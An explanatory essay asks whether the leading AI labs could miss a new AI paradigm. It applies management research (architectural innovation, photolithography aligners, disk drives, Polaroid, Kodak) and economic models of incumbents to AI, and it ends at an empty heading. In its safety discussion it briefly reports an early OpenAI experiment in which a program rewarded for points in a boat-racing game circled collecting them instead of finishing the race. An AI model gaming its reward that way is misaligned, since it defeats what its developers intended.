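# Could the leading AI labs miss the next AI paradigm?

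## What a new AI paradigm is, and what missing one would mean

In artificial intelligence, a paradigm is the basic method that most of the field builds on at a given time. The current one starts with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train the network to predict text, then train it further by trial and error on tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all made this way.

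A handful of companies are better at the current AI paradigm than anyone else. Management scholars have described many incumbents (firms established in one generation of a technology) that understood their product thoroughly and still lost to entrants (firms that came in with the next generation). Whether the leading AI labs could lose in the same way depends on what kind of change comes and on what counts as missing it.

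### The leading labs

As of December 2026, three companies train the strongest general-purpose models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their models score close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many tests into one scale. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since moved to the top of the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work.

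Other developers are a few months behind the leading labs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for models whose weights anyone may download. On December 3, the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, trailed by 177 days. The true lag may be longer, since the leading labs can keep stronger models private. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. But these followers mostly use the leaders' method, so a three-month lag is weak evidence about who would find a different one. New labs may be more relevant to that question. These are recently founded research companies, often started by people who left a leading lab, with large funding and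 little or no revenue.

### The method they share

The network inside a large language model is usually a transformer. Google researchers introduced this design in 2017, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in a publication also called Transformer. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its distinctive part is the attention layer. For every token, this layer scores how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the scores. In "The kettle was empty, so she filled it", the numbers for "it" can pick up information from "kettle". Other layers then process each token separately. Designers stack many layers of both kinds, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next.

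Pretraining sets the weights. Developers feed the network an enormous body of text and, at each position, check how much probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The penalty for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 costs about 3.0. Over N tokens the average penalty is

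L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Researchers call L the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower it. To predict well across a huge range of text, a network has to absorb a great deal about language, facts and code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the field's other techniques are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces.

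Scaling means enlarging the network, the body of text and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. The returns have not run out. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits a trend to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. It is unclear how much of this comes from size alone. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute, which would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better training methods. Whatever the cause,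 the figures are evidence against the view that the current paradigm is exhausted.

The last ingredient is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward. At first, people supplied the rewards by marking the answers they liked. Developers now increasingly use tasks with clear right answers, such as programming problems or mathematical proofs, and software grades the attempts. The effect can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to work done after pretraining, with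 pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onward. When training ends, developers freeze the weights. A deployed model can search the web or keep notes, but nothing it does changes the network.

### Four kinds of innovation

Management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied why seemingly minor improvements had sometimes wrecked established firms. They tested their answer on the makers of photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts fit together. For a room fan, component knowledge is knowing how the blade, motor, guard, control system and housing each work. Architectural knowledge is knowing how they must fit and act on one another to move air around a room. A fan maker can know everything about motors and blades and still design a bad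 portable fan because it lacks architectural knowledge.

An innovation can therefore overturn the basic ideas behind the parts, change the links between them, do both, or do neither, which gives a grid of four types. Henderson and Clark's example of modular innovation is a telephone, and their other examples are fans. The AI entries apply their scheme to a field they did not discuss.

| | Basic ideas behind the parts survive | Basic ideas behind the parts change |
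|---|---|---|
| **Links between parts survive** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor. In AI: better training data | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analogue one. In AI: another layer type in place of attention |
| **Links between parts change** | Architectural: a portable fan in place of a ceiling fan. In AI (arguably): known parts relinked so that a model learns while in use | Radical: central air conditioning. In AI: a brain-like learning algorithm |

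A firm that makes large ceiling fans, with the motor hidden from view and insulated against noise, would see at once that it lacked the skills to make central air conditioning, which requires compressors and refrigerants. The gaps in its knowledge would be harder to see with a portable fan, which looks like something it already makes. In a portable fan, the motor sits in the room beside the blade, the smaller size changes how motor, blade and airflow affect one another, and the weight of the housing starts to matter. Most of what the firm knows would still apply, but some of it would mislead its engineers, and they couldn't easily tell which parts.

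Firms develop this blind spot after their industry settles on a dominant design, the arrangement they go on refining without reopening the basic choices. Early cars had gasoline, electric or steam engines, and steering wheels or tillers. Once the industry had settled on a design, engineers stopped asking with each new model whether to use a gasoline engine. Companies also organise themselves around the dominant design. A fan maker, for example, has a motor group and a blade group that meet regularly. Much of a company's architectural knowledge, its understanding of how the parts fit together, then ends up in habits that nobody examines. The transformer, pretrained on text and then trained by reinforcement learning, is a fair candidate for AI's dominant design.

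### Placing changes in AI

Henderson and Clark defined a component as a physically distinct portion of a manufactured product. The nearest equivalents in an AI system are the network's layers, the training data, the two training stages and the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps it on task. The match is loose but good enough for classifying innovations in AI.

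Better training data is the easy case. Choosing how much code to include, an example from Raschka, refines one part of the system and leaves the rest unchanged. Established firms tend to do well at this kind of work, and the leading labs have the most practice at it.

Replacing attention with another kind of layer would change the idea behind one part of the system but leave the training text, the loss and the reinforcement learning as they were. The leading labs are already exploring this, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new designs. But a swap like this can change more than it first appears to. Henderson and Clark recount that established aircraft makers understood they would need expertise in jet engines but failed to see how the jet would change the interactions between the engine and the rest of the plane. Boeing rose to leadership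 partly as a result.

The architectural corner should interest a leading lab most, and the best candidate for it is continual learning, a system's ability to keep learning from experience while it is in use. Today training and use are separate. Developers already have a predictor, a procedure for updating weights, software that checks results, and a harness. If they linked these parts so that the outcome of each day's work updated the weights, the parts would immediately interact in new ways. New lessons could overwrite old skills, what a model learned from one customer could surface in its work for another, and a safety test run on Monday would no longer describe the model in use on Friday. Few of these problems are about any single part. The table includes "arguably" because the known parts may not suffice. If stable learning in use requires a new learning algorithm, the change moves toward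 the radical corner.

A brain-like algorithm would be radical because it would overturn both the reliance on vast data and the arrangement built around it. A person can learn to drive in some tens of hours of practice, whereas the system behind Waymo's self-driving cars has covered more than 200 million miles. But the category is not clear-cut, because AI already shares at least one algorithm with the brain. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in the 1980s, before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system runs on the same algorithm. Henderson and Clark allow for such cases by calling their distinctions "matters of degree", so one innovation may be more architectural or less radical than another.

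In machine learning, "architecture" means the layout of a neural network, its types of layers and the connections between them. Henderson and Clark use the word for the way any product's parts fit together. A new network architecture, such as a substitute for attention, may be only a modular innovation in their terms, while continual learning could be an architectural innovation even if the network's layers stayed the same.

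### Four ways to be blindsided

In the plainest sense, missing a paradigm means not seeing the change at all, which is probably the least common kind of miss among firms with large research staffs. Henderson and Clark describe a subtler kind, in which the information reaches an organisation but is screened out because its teams have learned what to ignore. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, so the head of at least one leading lab knows that a gap may exist. A lab could still fail to notice which idea fills it.

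A firm can also examine a new technology and reject it. In the mid-1950s, engineers at the American electronics company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio using technologies the company was already good at. RCA saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed so inferior. Sony, then small and fairly new, used the transistor radio to enter the American market, and for many years it licensed the technology from RCA. The AI equivalent would be rejecting a method because it scores badly on today's tests. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds models that simulate physical environments, describes the current ones as "GPT-2 equivalents". A method at that stage will compare badly with Claude whether or not it has a future.

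Both of these are failures of recognition. Xerox is an example of a failure of implementation, in which the incumbent accepts that the new technology matters but builds it badly. In the mid-1970s, rivals brought out copiers that were much smaller and more reliable than Xerox's. These machines required little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technologies. But it took Xerox almost eight years of false starts to produce a competitive machine, and in that time it lost half its market share.

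A firm can also arrive late and recover. Google researchers invented the transformer, OpenAI worked out how to scale it and sell it, and Google had to rush to catch up. Transformer's article still places Google a distant third, but Epoch's October figures put it three points behind the leader. Such a recovery relies on complementary assets, which are what a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as computing power, customers, data and distribution. A lab that has them can recover from being late if it can copy the method and the method doesn't improve too fast in the meantime.

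These outcomes matter for safety because they affect who has the first dangerous system. If the leading labs overlook or dismiss a method that works, only an outsider has it, without the people most experienced in testing and securing powerful models. If the labs adopt it but build it badly, several companies have versions they poorly understand, and those in a hurry have a reason to skimp on tests. If the labs recover quickly, the outsider's lead shrinks to months. The method also affects safety. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that models pretrained on human writing pick up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learned only from its own experience would not start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment, a program rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles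 collecting them instead of finishing the race.

Regulators face a similar problem of where to look. Some rules impose legal duties above a threshold of training compute. Pachocki has proposed that labs instead adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 look like the same model by loss alone. Anthropic also warns, in Lorica's account, that a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to squeeze more out of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss therefore already misses some progress within the current paradigm, at companies that governments watch closely. If one of those companies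 came late to a new method and caught up, officials would at least know which company to contact. If a new entrant alone developed the method, with little pretraining and modest compute, it might cross neither kind of limit.

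## Case studies of firms that misread a rearranged technology

According to Henderson and Clark, a company's communication channels, information filters and problem-solving strategies hold its architectural knowledge. These habits can mislead people who have forgotten that they rely on them.

Communication channels are the regular contacts between people, such as the weekly meeting of a fan maker's motor and blade groups, which continues long after people stop thinking about its purpose. An information filter is a settled sense of which information matters. The fan's control designers learn that they need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, so they stop following news about materials. Problem-solving strategies are the fixes engineers try first. If adjusting the motor and housing together has always made fans quieter, they start there.

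These habits save a lot of time while the design stays the same, but they make people miss the warning when the links between parts change. If a new motor material began to affect the controls, the news would reach people who had learned to ignore it. With a portable fan, the motor and blade designers keep meeting, and they may discover only when the product fails that they have been discussing the wrong things.

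In the 1970s, a new kind of high-strength steel allowed thinner, lighter body panels, and one carmaker's engineers used their usual methods to design a hood with it. In testing, the hood shook in time with the engine. The engineers discovered that no one quite knew why their methods worked well with ordinary steel. Recipes for training large language models probably also contain plenty of methods that work for reasons no one fully understands.

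An incumbent can recognise the problem and still fail to fix it. An entrant can organise itself around the new design from the start, while an incumbent has to work out which of its habits still hold and is tempted to patch the old ones because replacing them is expensive and causes friction. RCA remained a follower in portable radios even after Sony's success was obvious, while Sony released models with better sound and then FM reception. Xerox also made false starts with small copiers after its rivals had shown what customers wanted.

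### The photolithography study

Clark had formed the idea while working with the car and ceramics industries. To explore it further, he and Henderson studied the photolithographic aligner industry, where firms were much smaller and innovation was much faster. They collected research costs and sales for every product-development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial machine began, to 1986. They contacted at least one member of each project's team, and between March 1987 and May 1988 interviewed more than a hundred people, most for about two hours. They used company records when available and sent draft histories to the interviewees for correction.

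An aligner transfers a circuit pattern to a silicon wafer by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating called resist. A chip may need twenty patterned layers, each lined up precisely with the last. The first machines, contact aligners, held the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Later generations changed how the mask, lens, light and wafer worked together, but the basic ideas behind the parts remained, and engineers could reuse much of their technical knowledge.

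The table gives the leader's share of each generation's inflation-adjusted sales from 1962 to 1986, and how the previous leader did in the new generation.

| Generation | Main change | Leader | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Mask touches wafer | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors project the mask's image in a scan | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
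| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area of the wafer at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Larger lenses, and a fresh alignment at each site | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

A new firm took the lead at each of four changes of technological generation. In nearly every case, the established firm had invested heavily in the next generation and got very little for it. This weakens the argument that a leading AI lab is safe because it spends on new approaches, since these firms invested in the right technology and still misunderstood it.

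Second-generation steppers were still early in their commercial life in 1986, so Nikon's 70% share is provisional. The lead also changed hands once within a single generation. Kulicke and Soffa sold the first commercially successful aligner in 1965 and held nearly all of a very small market for years, until Cobilt and Kasper Instruments displaced them with their own contact aligners. Leaders in this business could evidently lose their position without an architectural innovation.

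### Kasper, Perkin-Elmer and GCA

By 1973 Kasper supplied about half the market for contact aligners. That year it became the first company to offer one that could hold the mask slightly away from the wafer, which was the central idea of the next generation of aligners. Canon later made a success of that idea.

Kasper's engineers were good, and in five years they had cut the smallest feature their machines could print from fifteen microns to five. But they treated the proximity machine as a contact aligner with an extra setting. In a contact aligner, the gap mechanism only separates the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up, so its precision hardly affects the result. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer during the exposure. Its accuracy depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on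 its own design. Kasper modified the old mechanism slightly and put the product on sale. Nearly half of the aligners it sold from 1974 onward had the proximity setting, but customers rarely used it.

When those customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed much of the trouble on errors in how the customers processed their wafers. Processing errors had been the main cause of problems with contact aligners, and everyone at Kasper "knew" that the gap mechanism was fine. Later a Kasper team examined Canon's proximity aligner, judged it by the criteria they used for their own machines, and pronounced it "merely a copy". They did not notice Canon's redesigned gap mechanism because they did not think gap mechanisms were important. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

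A leading AI lab could repeat that evaluation almost exactly. In many tests of today's models, a model with frozen weights gets each question once. A rival's system that learned while in use might look mediocre on such a test, which would give it nothing to learn from, and the team running the comparison could reasonably conclude that it was a weaker version of their own model.

Perkin-Elmer's engineers compared their scanning aligners with steppers by forecasting how each component of the two systems would improve. Their forecasts were accurate, but they failed to see how better resists and better lenses would interact, and that interaction gave steppers a decisive advantage. Anyone who forecasts AI progress by extrapolating chips, data and algorithms separately could make the same mistake.

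GCA, which beat Perkin-Elmer, also began by calling the next machine, Nikon's second-generation stepper, a copy. It later recognised the threat fully but still could not build a competitive answer. Its engineers worked in departments organised by component, and the contacts between departments followed the layout of the first-generation stepper. The engineers could push each component to its limits, but Nikon's advantage came from how it joined the optical system to the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA had that as their job. A lab with separate groups for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the harness would have a similar problem if a new method depended on joining the three.

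Lenses offer a plainer explanation for GCA's defeat. In *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, the economist Hiroyuki Chuma (2005) points out that Nikon and Canon had superior lens technology of their own, while GCA depended on outside suppliers, especially the German firm Carl Zeiss. He counts this among the reasons GCA eventually left the market. Henderson and Clark accept that other factors played a part in all three defeats. For Kasper, they mention trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and rapid changes of top management. The cases can't show how much of GCA's loss was due to its departments and how much to its lenses.

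### Nikon, Canon and ASML

Nikon had the largest share of the world market by 1990. Canon, which had lost its lead to Perkin-Elmer in the 1970s, recovered by moving into steppers, and until about 1995 the two companies together held 70 to 75% of the market. Then ASML, a Dutch company spun off from the electronics firm Philips in 1984, overtook them both. By Chuma's figures, ASML had less than 10% of the market in 1990, about 30% in 2000 and more than 50% in 2002. The change came later by Silicon Semiconductor's count of units shipped, in which ASML rose from 22.4% in 2001 to 57.0% in 2011, while Nikon fell from 41.6% to 27.8% and Canon from 34.8% to 15.2%.

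Nikon also lost despite having excellent parts. It sued ASML for infringing seven basic patents, and in 2004 ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay Nikon $147 million in licence fees. Some Japanese specialists therefore expected Nikon's decline to be temporary, and blamed it on the troubles of Japanese chipmakers, its natural customers. Chuma tested this explanation against yearly market shares from 1986 to 2003. Nikon's share did rise and fall with Japan's place in the world chip industry, but it also dropped when machines using deep ultraviolet light took over, even after he allowed for Japan's decline. With so few yearly observations, this evidence is suggestive at best.

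Chuma's own explanation doesn't fit easily with the story of GCA. By the late 1990s circuit patterns were so fine that a printing error could come from the lens, the mask, the resist or the chipmaker's process, and no single company could trace it alone. ASML bought most of its key components from Philips, Zeiss and their affiliates, and built its machines as distinct modules. Each machine still needed weeks of adjustment, but Chuma thinks the modules gave ASML a rough map of the machine that its staff, suppliers and customers could all use to discuss where a fault might be. He calls this "interim modularity". Dividing the work by component had hidden the interactions from GCA's engineers, but ASML's modules helped its people find them. The difference may be that ASML's people used the division to talk with those working on other parts, and GCA's engineers didn't.

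The gap has since become enormous. ASML moved on to extreme ultraviolet light, while Canon, according to Fortune (2024), spent more than a decade on nanoimprint, which stamps a circuit design directly onto the wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML shipped 48 extreme ultraviolet machines in 2025, along with 131 immersion machines, which print through a layer of liquid. Nikon sold no immersion machines in its 2026 fiscal year and only three of a simpler type, according to van Gerven's *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (2026). Canon's misfortune differs from Kasper's because Canon looked well beyond its existing method, but the alternative it backed took far longer to become a product.

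A firm can also give up on an old technology too soon. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined the "unexpectedly long old age" of optical lithography. Researchers had been working on X-ray, ion-beam and electron-beam machines since at least the 1970s, but by 1990 none of these was in wide use. Meanwhile, the features that optical machines could print had shrunk from fifteen to twenty microns to less than half a micron. Advising the industry's leaders to abandon optical lithography would have been a mistake for decades. Critics who want the leading labs to move off large language models could be making the same error, especially since pretraining loss is falling faster than before.

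### Customers and managers' beliefs

The incumbents Henderson and Clark studied built the new technology badly. Clayton Christensen, of Harvard Business School, described firms that left new technology to others even when they had the skill to make it. His *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) explains how entrants used new computer disk drive designs to serve new segments of the market. The drives improved quickly, the entrants took the established markets too, and most of the firms that had founded the industry disappeared from it.

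Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, trace these failures to customers, whose demands shape where a company invests. Suppose a drive maker's engineers have a smaller drive that holds less data. The firm's main customers build large computers and want more storage, so the managers backing the small drive have no orders to show, and the budget goes to managers who do. Nobody in this account has misunderstood the technology. An excerpt on ReadingGroupGuides from Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* credits the best firms' successes to the same habit of listening to customers. Economists have since estimated how much of the delay in the drive industry came from firms' fear that a new product would take sales from their old one (cannibalization).

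Computing power is scarce at an AI lab, as engineering budgets were at drive makers. A lab would fail in the same way if it kept moving chips from a promising method to work that paying customers had asked for.

Few disk drive firms survived, whether established or new. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all except IBM's disk operation had failed or been bought by 1995. Another 129 firms entered during that period, and 109 of them failed. Even if the leading labs did miss the next AI paradigm, most new labs would probably miss it too, or find it and still fail.

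Polaroid's problem was its belief that it should make its money from film, as a razor maker does from blades. The company led the market for instant photography, and from the late 1940s to the late 1970s its sales grew by an average of 23% a year and its profit by 17%, according to a lecture at MIT (Davies 2009). Polaroid also believed in large, long-term research, and members of its digital imaging group thought that digital cameras were the future. But digital cameras use no film, and according to Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, senior managers overruled the group and moved it to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001.

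Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, use the case of Polaroid to argue that research on why established firms adapt badly had paid too little attention to how managers understand their business. The case is awkward for the leading labs because Polaroid's serious commitment to research did not help it. A lab that earns its money by running one model for millions of people might have similar trouble with a method that needs a separate, constantly changing model for each customer.

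These explanations would look different inside a lab. If Henderson and Clark's mechanism were at work, the lab would have a funded project with disappointing results, and staff who thought a rival's system was nothing new. If customers' demands were directing the funding, it would have a good prototype whose team lacked the computing power to scale it up. A lab in Polaroid's position would have a healthy research group whose work never became a product. In all three cases, outsiders would see a lab that is aware of the new method, so they can learn little about the risk from a chief executive's statement that the company is exploring it.

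### Lepore against Christensen

In June 2014 the historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's idea, by then famous as "disruptive innovation", in the New Yorker. *The Innovator's Dilemma* drew on disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel, and according to Slate (2014), she found facts in each that contradicted its account. Seagate, one of the book's best-known victims, was still a leading maker of disk drives, while many of the upstarts had failed. U.S. Steel had suffered more from labour problems than from mini-mills, the small, cheap steel plants that Christensen blamed, and it remained the largest steelmaker in the United States. The theory had also predicted badly, since Christensen expected the iPhone to fail in 2007. Lepore also thought it circular, because it assumes that any established company that fails did so because it didn't disrupt.

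Jill Lepore objected to Christensen's disk-drive data. He had counted a firm as a success if its revenue reached $50 million in any one year between 1977 and 1989, even if it collapsed soon afterwards. An entrant that had one good year and then vanished would therefore be counted as having beaten the incumbents.

Christensen replied in an interview with Businessweek, part of which appears in History News Network's *Harvard business school professor stunned by Jill Lepore's attack on his book*. He agreed that people used the word "disruption" for almost anything, but accused Lepore of a "criminal act of dishonesty" and said that his later books and articles had dealt with every point she made about the book. This was an objection to her reading of his work, and it doesn't settle any of the facts. He was more specific about steel, and Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen* quotes him as saying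 that U.S. Steel still made sheet steel for the top of the market but had been "driven out everywhere else".

Michael Raynor, Christensen's co-author on a later book, answered Lepore in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. He compared U.S. Steel with Nucor, which entered the business with mini-mills. In 1966 U.S. Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion and Nucor $21 million. By 2012 their revenues were nearly equal, at $19.3 billion and $19.4 billion. Raynor defends the $50 million threshold for success by arguing that any definition is arbitrary, because every company fails eventually, and that Lepore never showed that a different threshold would change the result. He concedes that Apple succeeded with the iPhone by going straight for its rivals' core customers, a strategy that, under the theory, is unlikely to work for an entrant.

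Raynor's argument about steel is stronger than Lepore's, but she has a point about Seagate, which, like Google with language models, fell behind once and still ended up among the leaders. Slate's reviewer thought she had cherry-picked her other examples as much as Christensen had cherry-picked his. For the disk-drive industry, Lepore's *A Note about Sources* (2014) lists mainly company histories, press reports and oral histories, whereas Christensen had data on every drive introduced worldwide in the period he studied. Her sources allowed her to cast doubt on his accounts of particular firms, but not to redo his count for the whole industry.

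Raynor agrees with critics of disruption theory that case studies cannot test it, because it deals in probabilities. Case studies can show that a route to success exists and explain how it works, but a test needs a whole population of firms. In his own experiment, business students and executives guessed which of a set of new businesses launched by Intel would succeed, and those who used the theory were up to 50% more accurate. This is only one experiment, by an advocate of the theory, and since 50% is the maximum, the typical gain may have been much smaller. According to *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, others have published few quantitative tests, and those tests don't confirm the theory.

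### Failures told in hindsight

Henderson and Clark chose photolithography partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation hurting established firms. That makes their study useful for understanding how such failures happen, but not for estimating how often they do. They covered every project in the industry, including any that didn't fit their argument. But there may be many other industries in which the leaders adapted to a rearranged design without much trouble, and which no well-known paper has covered.

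The same selection weakens the explanation as well as the rate. GCA organised its engineers by component, but the study includes little about how Nikon organised its own. If Nikon also had component departments, they don't explain GCA's failure. Testing the explanation would require comparing firms that adapted with firms that didn't, and no leader in photolithography adapted.

The evidence also depends on memory. The interviews took place in 1987 and 1988 and covered projects as far back as 1962. By the time of the interviews, everyone knew who had won, and Kasper had been out of the business for six years. A Kasper team's judgement that Canon's machine was a copy turned out to be disastrous, so people remember it. Kasper's engineers may also have correctly dismissed other machines as copies, and nobody would have had a reason to mention those cases. Sending the draft histories back to the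 interviewees would catch a wrong date but not a mistake they all shared.

*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2023) notes that Kodak's failure to move from film to digital is usually blamed on inertia, as in an article that Henderson co-wrote in 2005. The study itself finds little inertia, based on organisational charts, executives' speeches, technical reports and the staff newspaper from the half-century before Kodak's bankruptcy. Kodak spent heavily on research, sold several digital products, bought promising imaging companies and, from the 1980s, set up separate units for digital technology. It went bankrupt despite doing most of what researchers advise incumbents to do.

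Dismissive remarks about a rival method in a leading lab's internal documents today will read like Kasper's verdict on Canon if the lab loses its place, and like good judgement if it stays on top. Case studies can avoid this hindsight by using opinions that people wrote down before they knew the outcome. AI research has many of these in its dated papers and public arguments.

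## Economic models of why established firms hold back, and tests of them

An established firm can hold back because it misjudges a new technology, but it can also understand the technology and calculate that it is better off waiting. Economists define a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it would earn with the innovation minus the profit it would earn without it. Since an incumbent already earns money from the old technology, it may have less to gain than a newcomer.

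### Three models and one example

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, considered a monopolist that no newcomer can challenge. Suppose it earns 100 a year, and a new technology would raise this to 130. The monopolist would gain only 30, because the new profit replaces the old. A newcomer who could use the same invention to take the whole market would gain 130. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate the replacement effect.

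Arrow's proof concerned inventions that lower the cost of making each unit. For a large saving, the newcomer's gain exceeds the monopolist's by the monopolist's old profit, which here is 100. For a small saving, the monopolist still gains less because it limits output to keep its price high, so it saves on fewer units. The gap never exceeds the old profit, so it matters less as the invention becomes more valuable. If the technology were worth 1,000 a year, the monopolist would gain 900 and the newcomer 1,000, so the monopolist would still have a strong incentive to invest.

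Few monopolists can count on that much protection. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens if a newcomer will get the technology whenever the incumbent doesn't. Suppose the newcomer would then earn 60, and competition would cut the incumbent's profit to 50. The incumbent would earn 130 if it got the technology first, so it would gain 80 by doing so, while the newcomer would gain only 60. The incumbent can afford to outspend the newcomer because one monopolist earns more than two competitors do together, 130 against 110.

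Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that this contest works like an auction, in which the firm that spends the most is sure to win the patent. The incumbent's advantage disappears if the new technology would make the old one worthless. The incumbent would then be left with nothing if it lost, so each side would gain 130 by winning.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the winner of a patent race might sell its patent. A newcomer that is better at research would then win and sell to the incumbent. In the paper's example, the two firms together earn 110 if they compete and 130 if only the incumbent has the technology, so a sale gives them an extra 20 to share. For a leading lab, the equivalent would be to let another company find the method and then buy that company.

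Research is also less predictable than an auction. In Reinganum (1983), *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, spending more raises a firm's success rate, h, which shortens the expected wait for a discovery but doesn't fix its date. The probability that the firm makes the discovery before time t is 1 − e^(−ht). Until someone makes the discovery, the incumbent keeps collecting 100 a year. By making it sooner, the incumbent would end that income sooner, while the newcomer has no income to lose.

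The same figures can illustrate a rough version of Reinganum's argument. Let q be the chance that the newcomer succeeds if the incumbent doesn't. The incumbent's gain from making the discovery is 30 × (1 − q), plus q times its gain when the newcomer is certain to succeed.

| Newcomer's chance of success (q) | Incumbent's gain if the newcomer would share the market | Incumbent's gain if the newcomer would take it all |
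|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 35 | 40 |
| 60% | 60 | 90 |
| 100% | 80 | 130 |
| **Newcomer's own gain** | **60** | **130** |

Arrow's monopolist faces no threat and gains 30, while Gilbert and Newbery's faces a certain threat and gains 80. If the newcomer would share the market, the incumbent has more to gain than the newcomer only when q, the probability of the threat, is above 60%. If the newcomer would take the whole market, the incumbent never has more to gain.

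The result depends on details that are hard to observe from outside. Gilbert notes that if the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant, even when discovery is uncertain. In Etro's *Innovation by Leaders*, the leader also invests more than any outsider, provided that anyone can enter the race and the leader can commit to its research spending in advance. A lab's long-term contracts for computing power look a little like such a commitment, but the lab could use the same chips to scale up its current method.

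An incumbent can invest more than any rival and still probably lose. Gilbert imagines one incumbent and eight challengers, all equally good at research. If the incumbent invests twice as much as each challenger, it has a 20% chance of making the next discovery. An entrant's victory is therefore weak evidence that the incumbent held back.

### Henderson's test: spending or skill

An economist can't tell from a poor product alone whether a firm spent too little on a new technology or spent plenty but did the work badly. For example, an incumbent that spent $90 million but got a third as much from each dollar as its rivals would get the same result as a rival that spent $30 million.

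Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, separated the two explanations using the photolithography industry she had studied with Clark. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the industry was unusual in that every innovation in her data was economically incremental, so incumbents had good reason to invest. Some of these innovations were nonetheless organisationally radical, because they upset the way firms were used to working. If incumbents did badly only with the organisationally radical machines, a lack of incentive could not be the reason.

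Henderson found that established firms invested more than entrants in incremental innovation, as the economic theory predicts. They also spent heavily on the radical machines, but their research on these was significantly less productive than the entrants'. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to explain Perkin-Elmer's fall. She also warned that tests of the economic theory will give spurious or noisy results unless they allow for organisational effects.

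The paper adds a comparison of research productivity to the case histories, but it does not independently confirm Henderson and Clark's mechanism because it covers the same industry in the same period.

### Igami's test: disk drives

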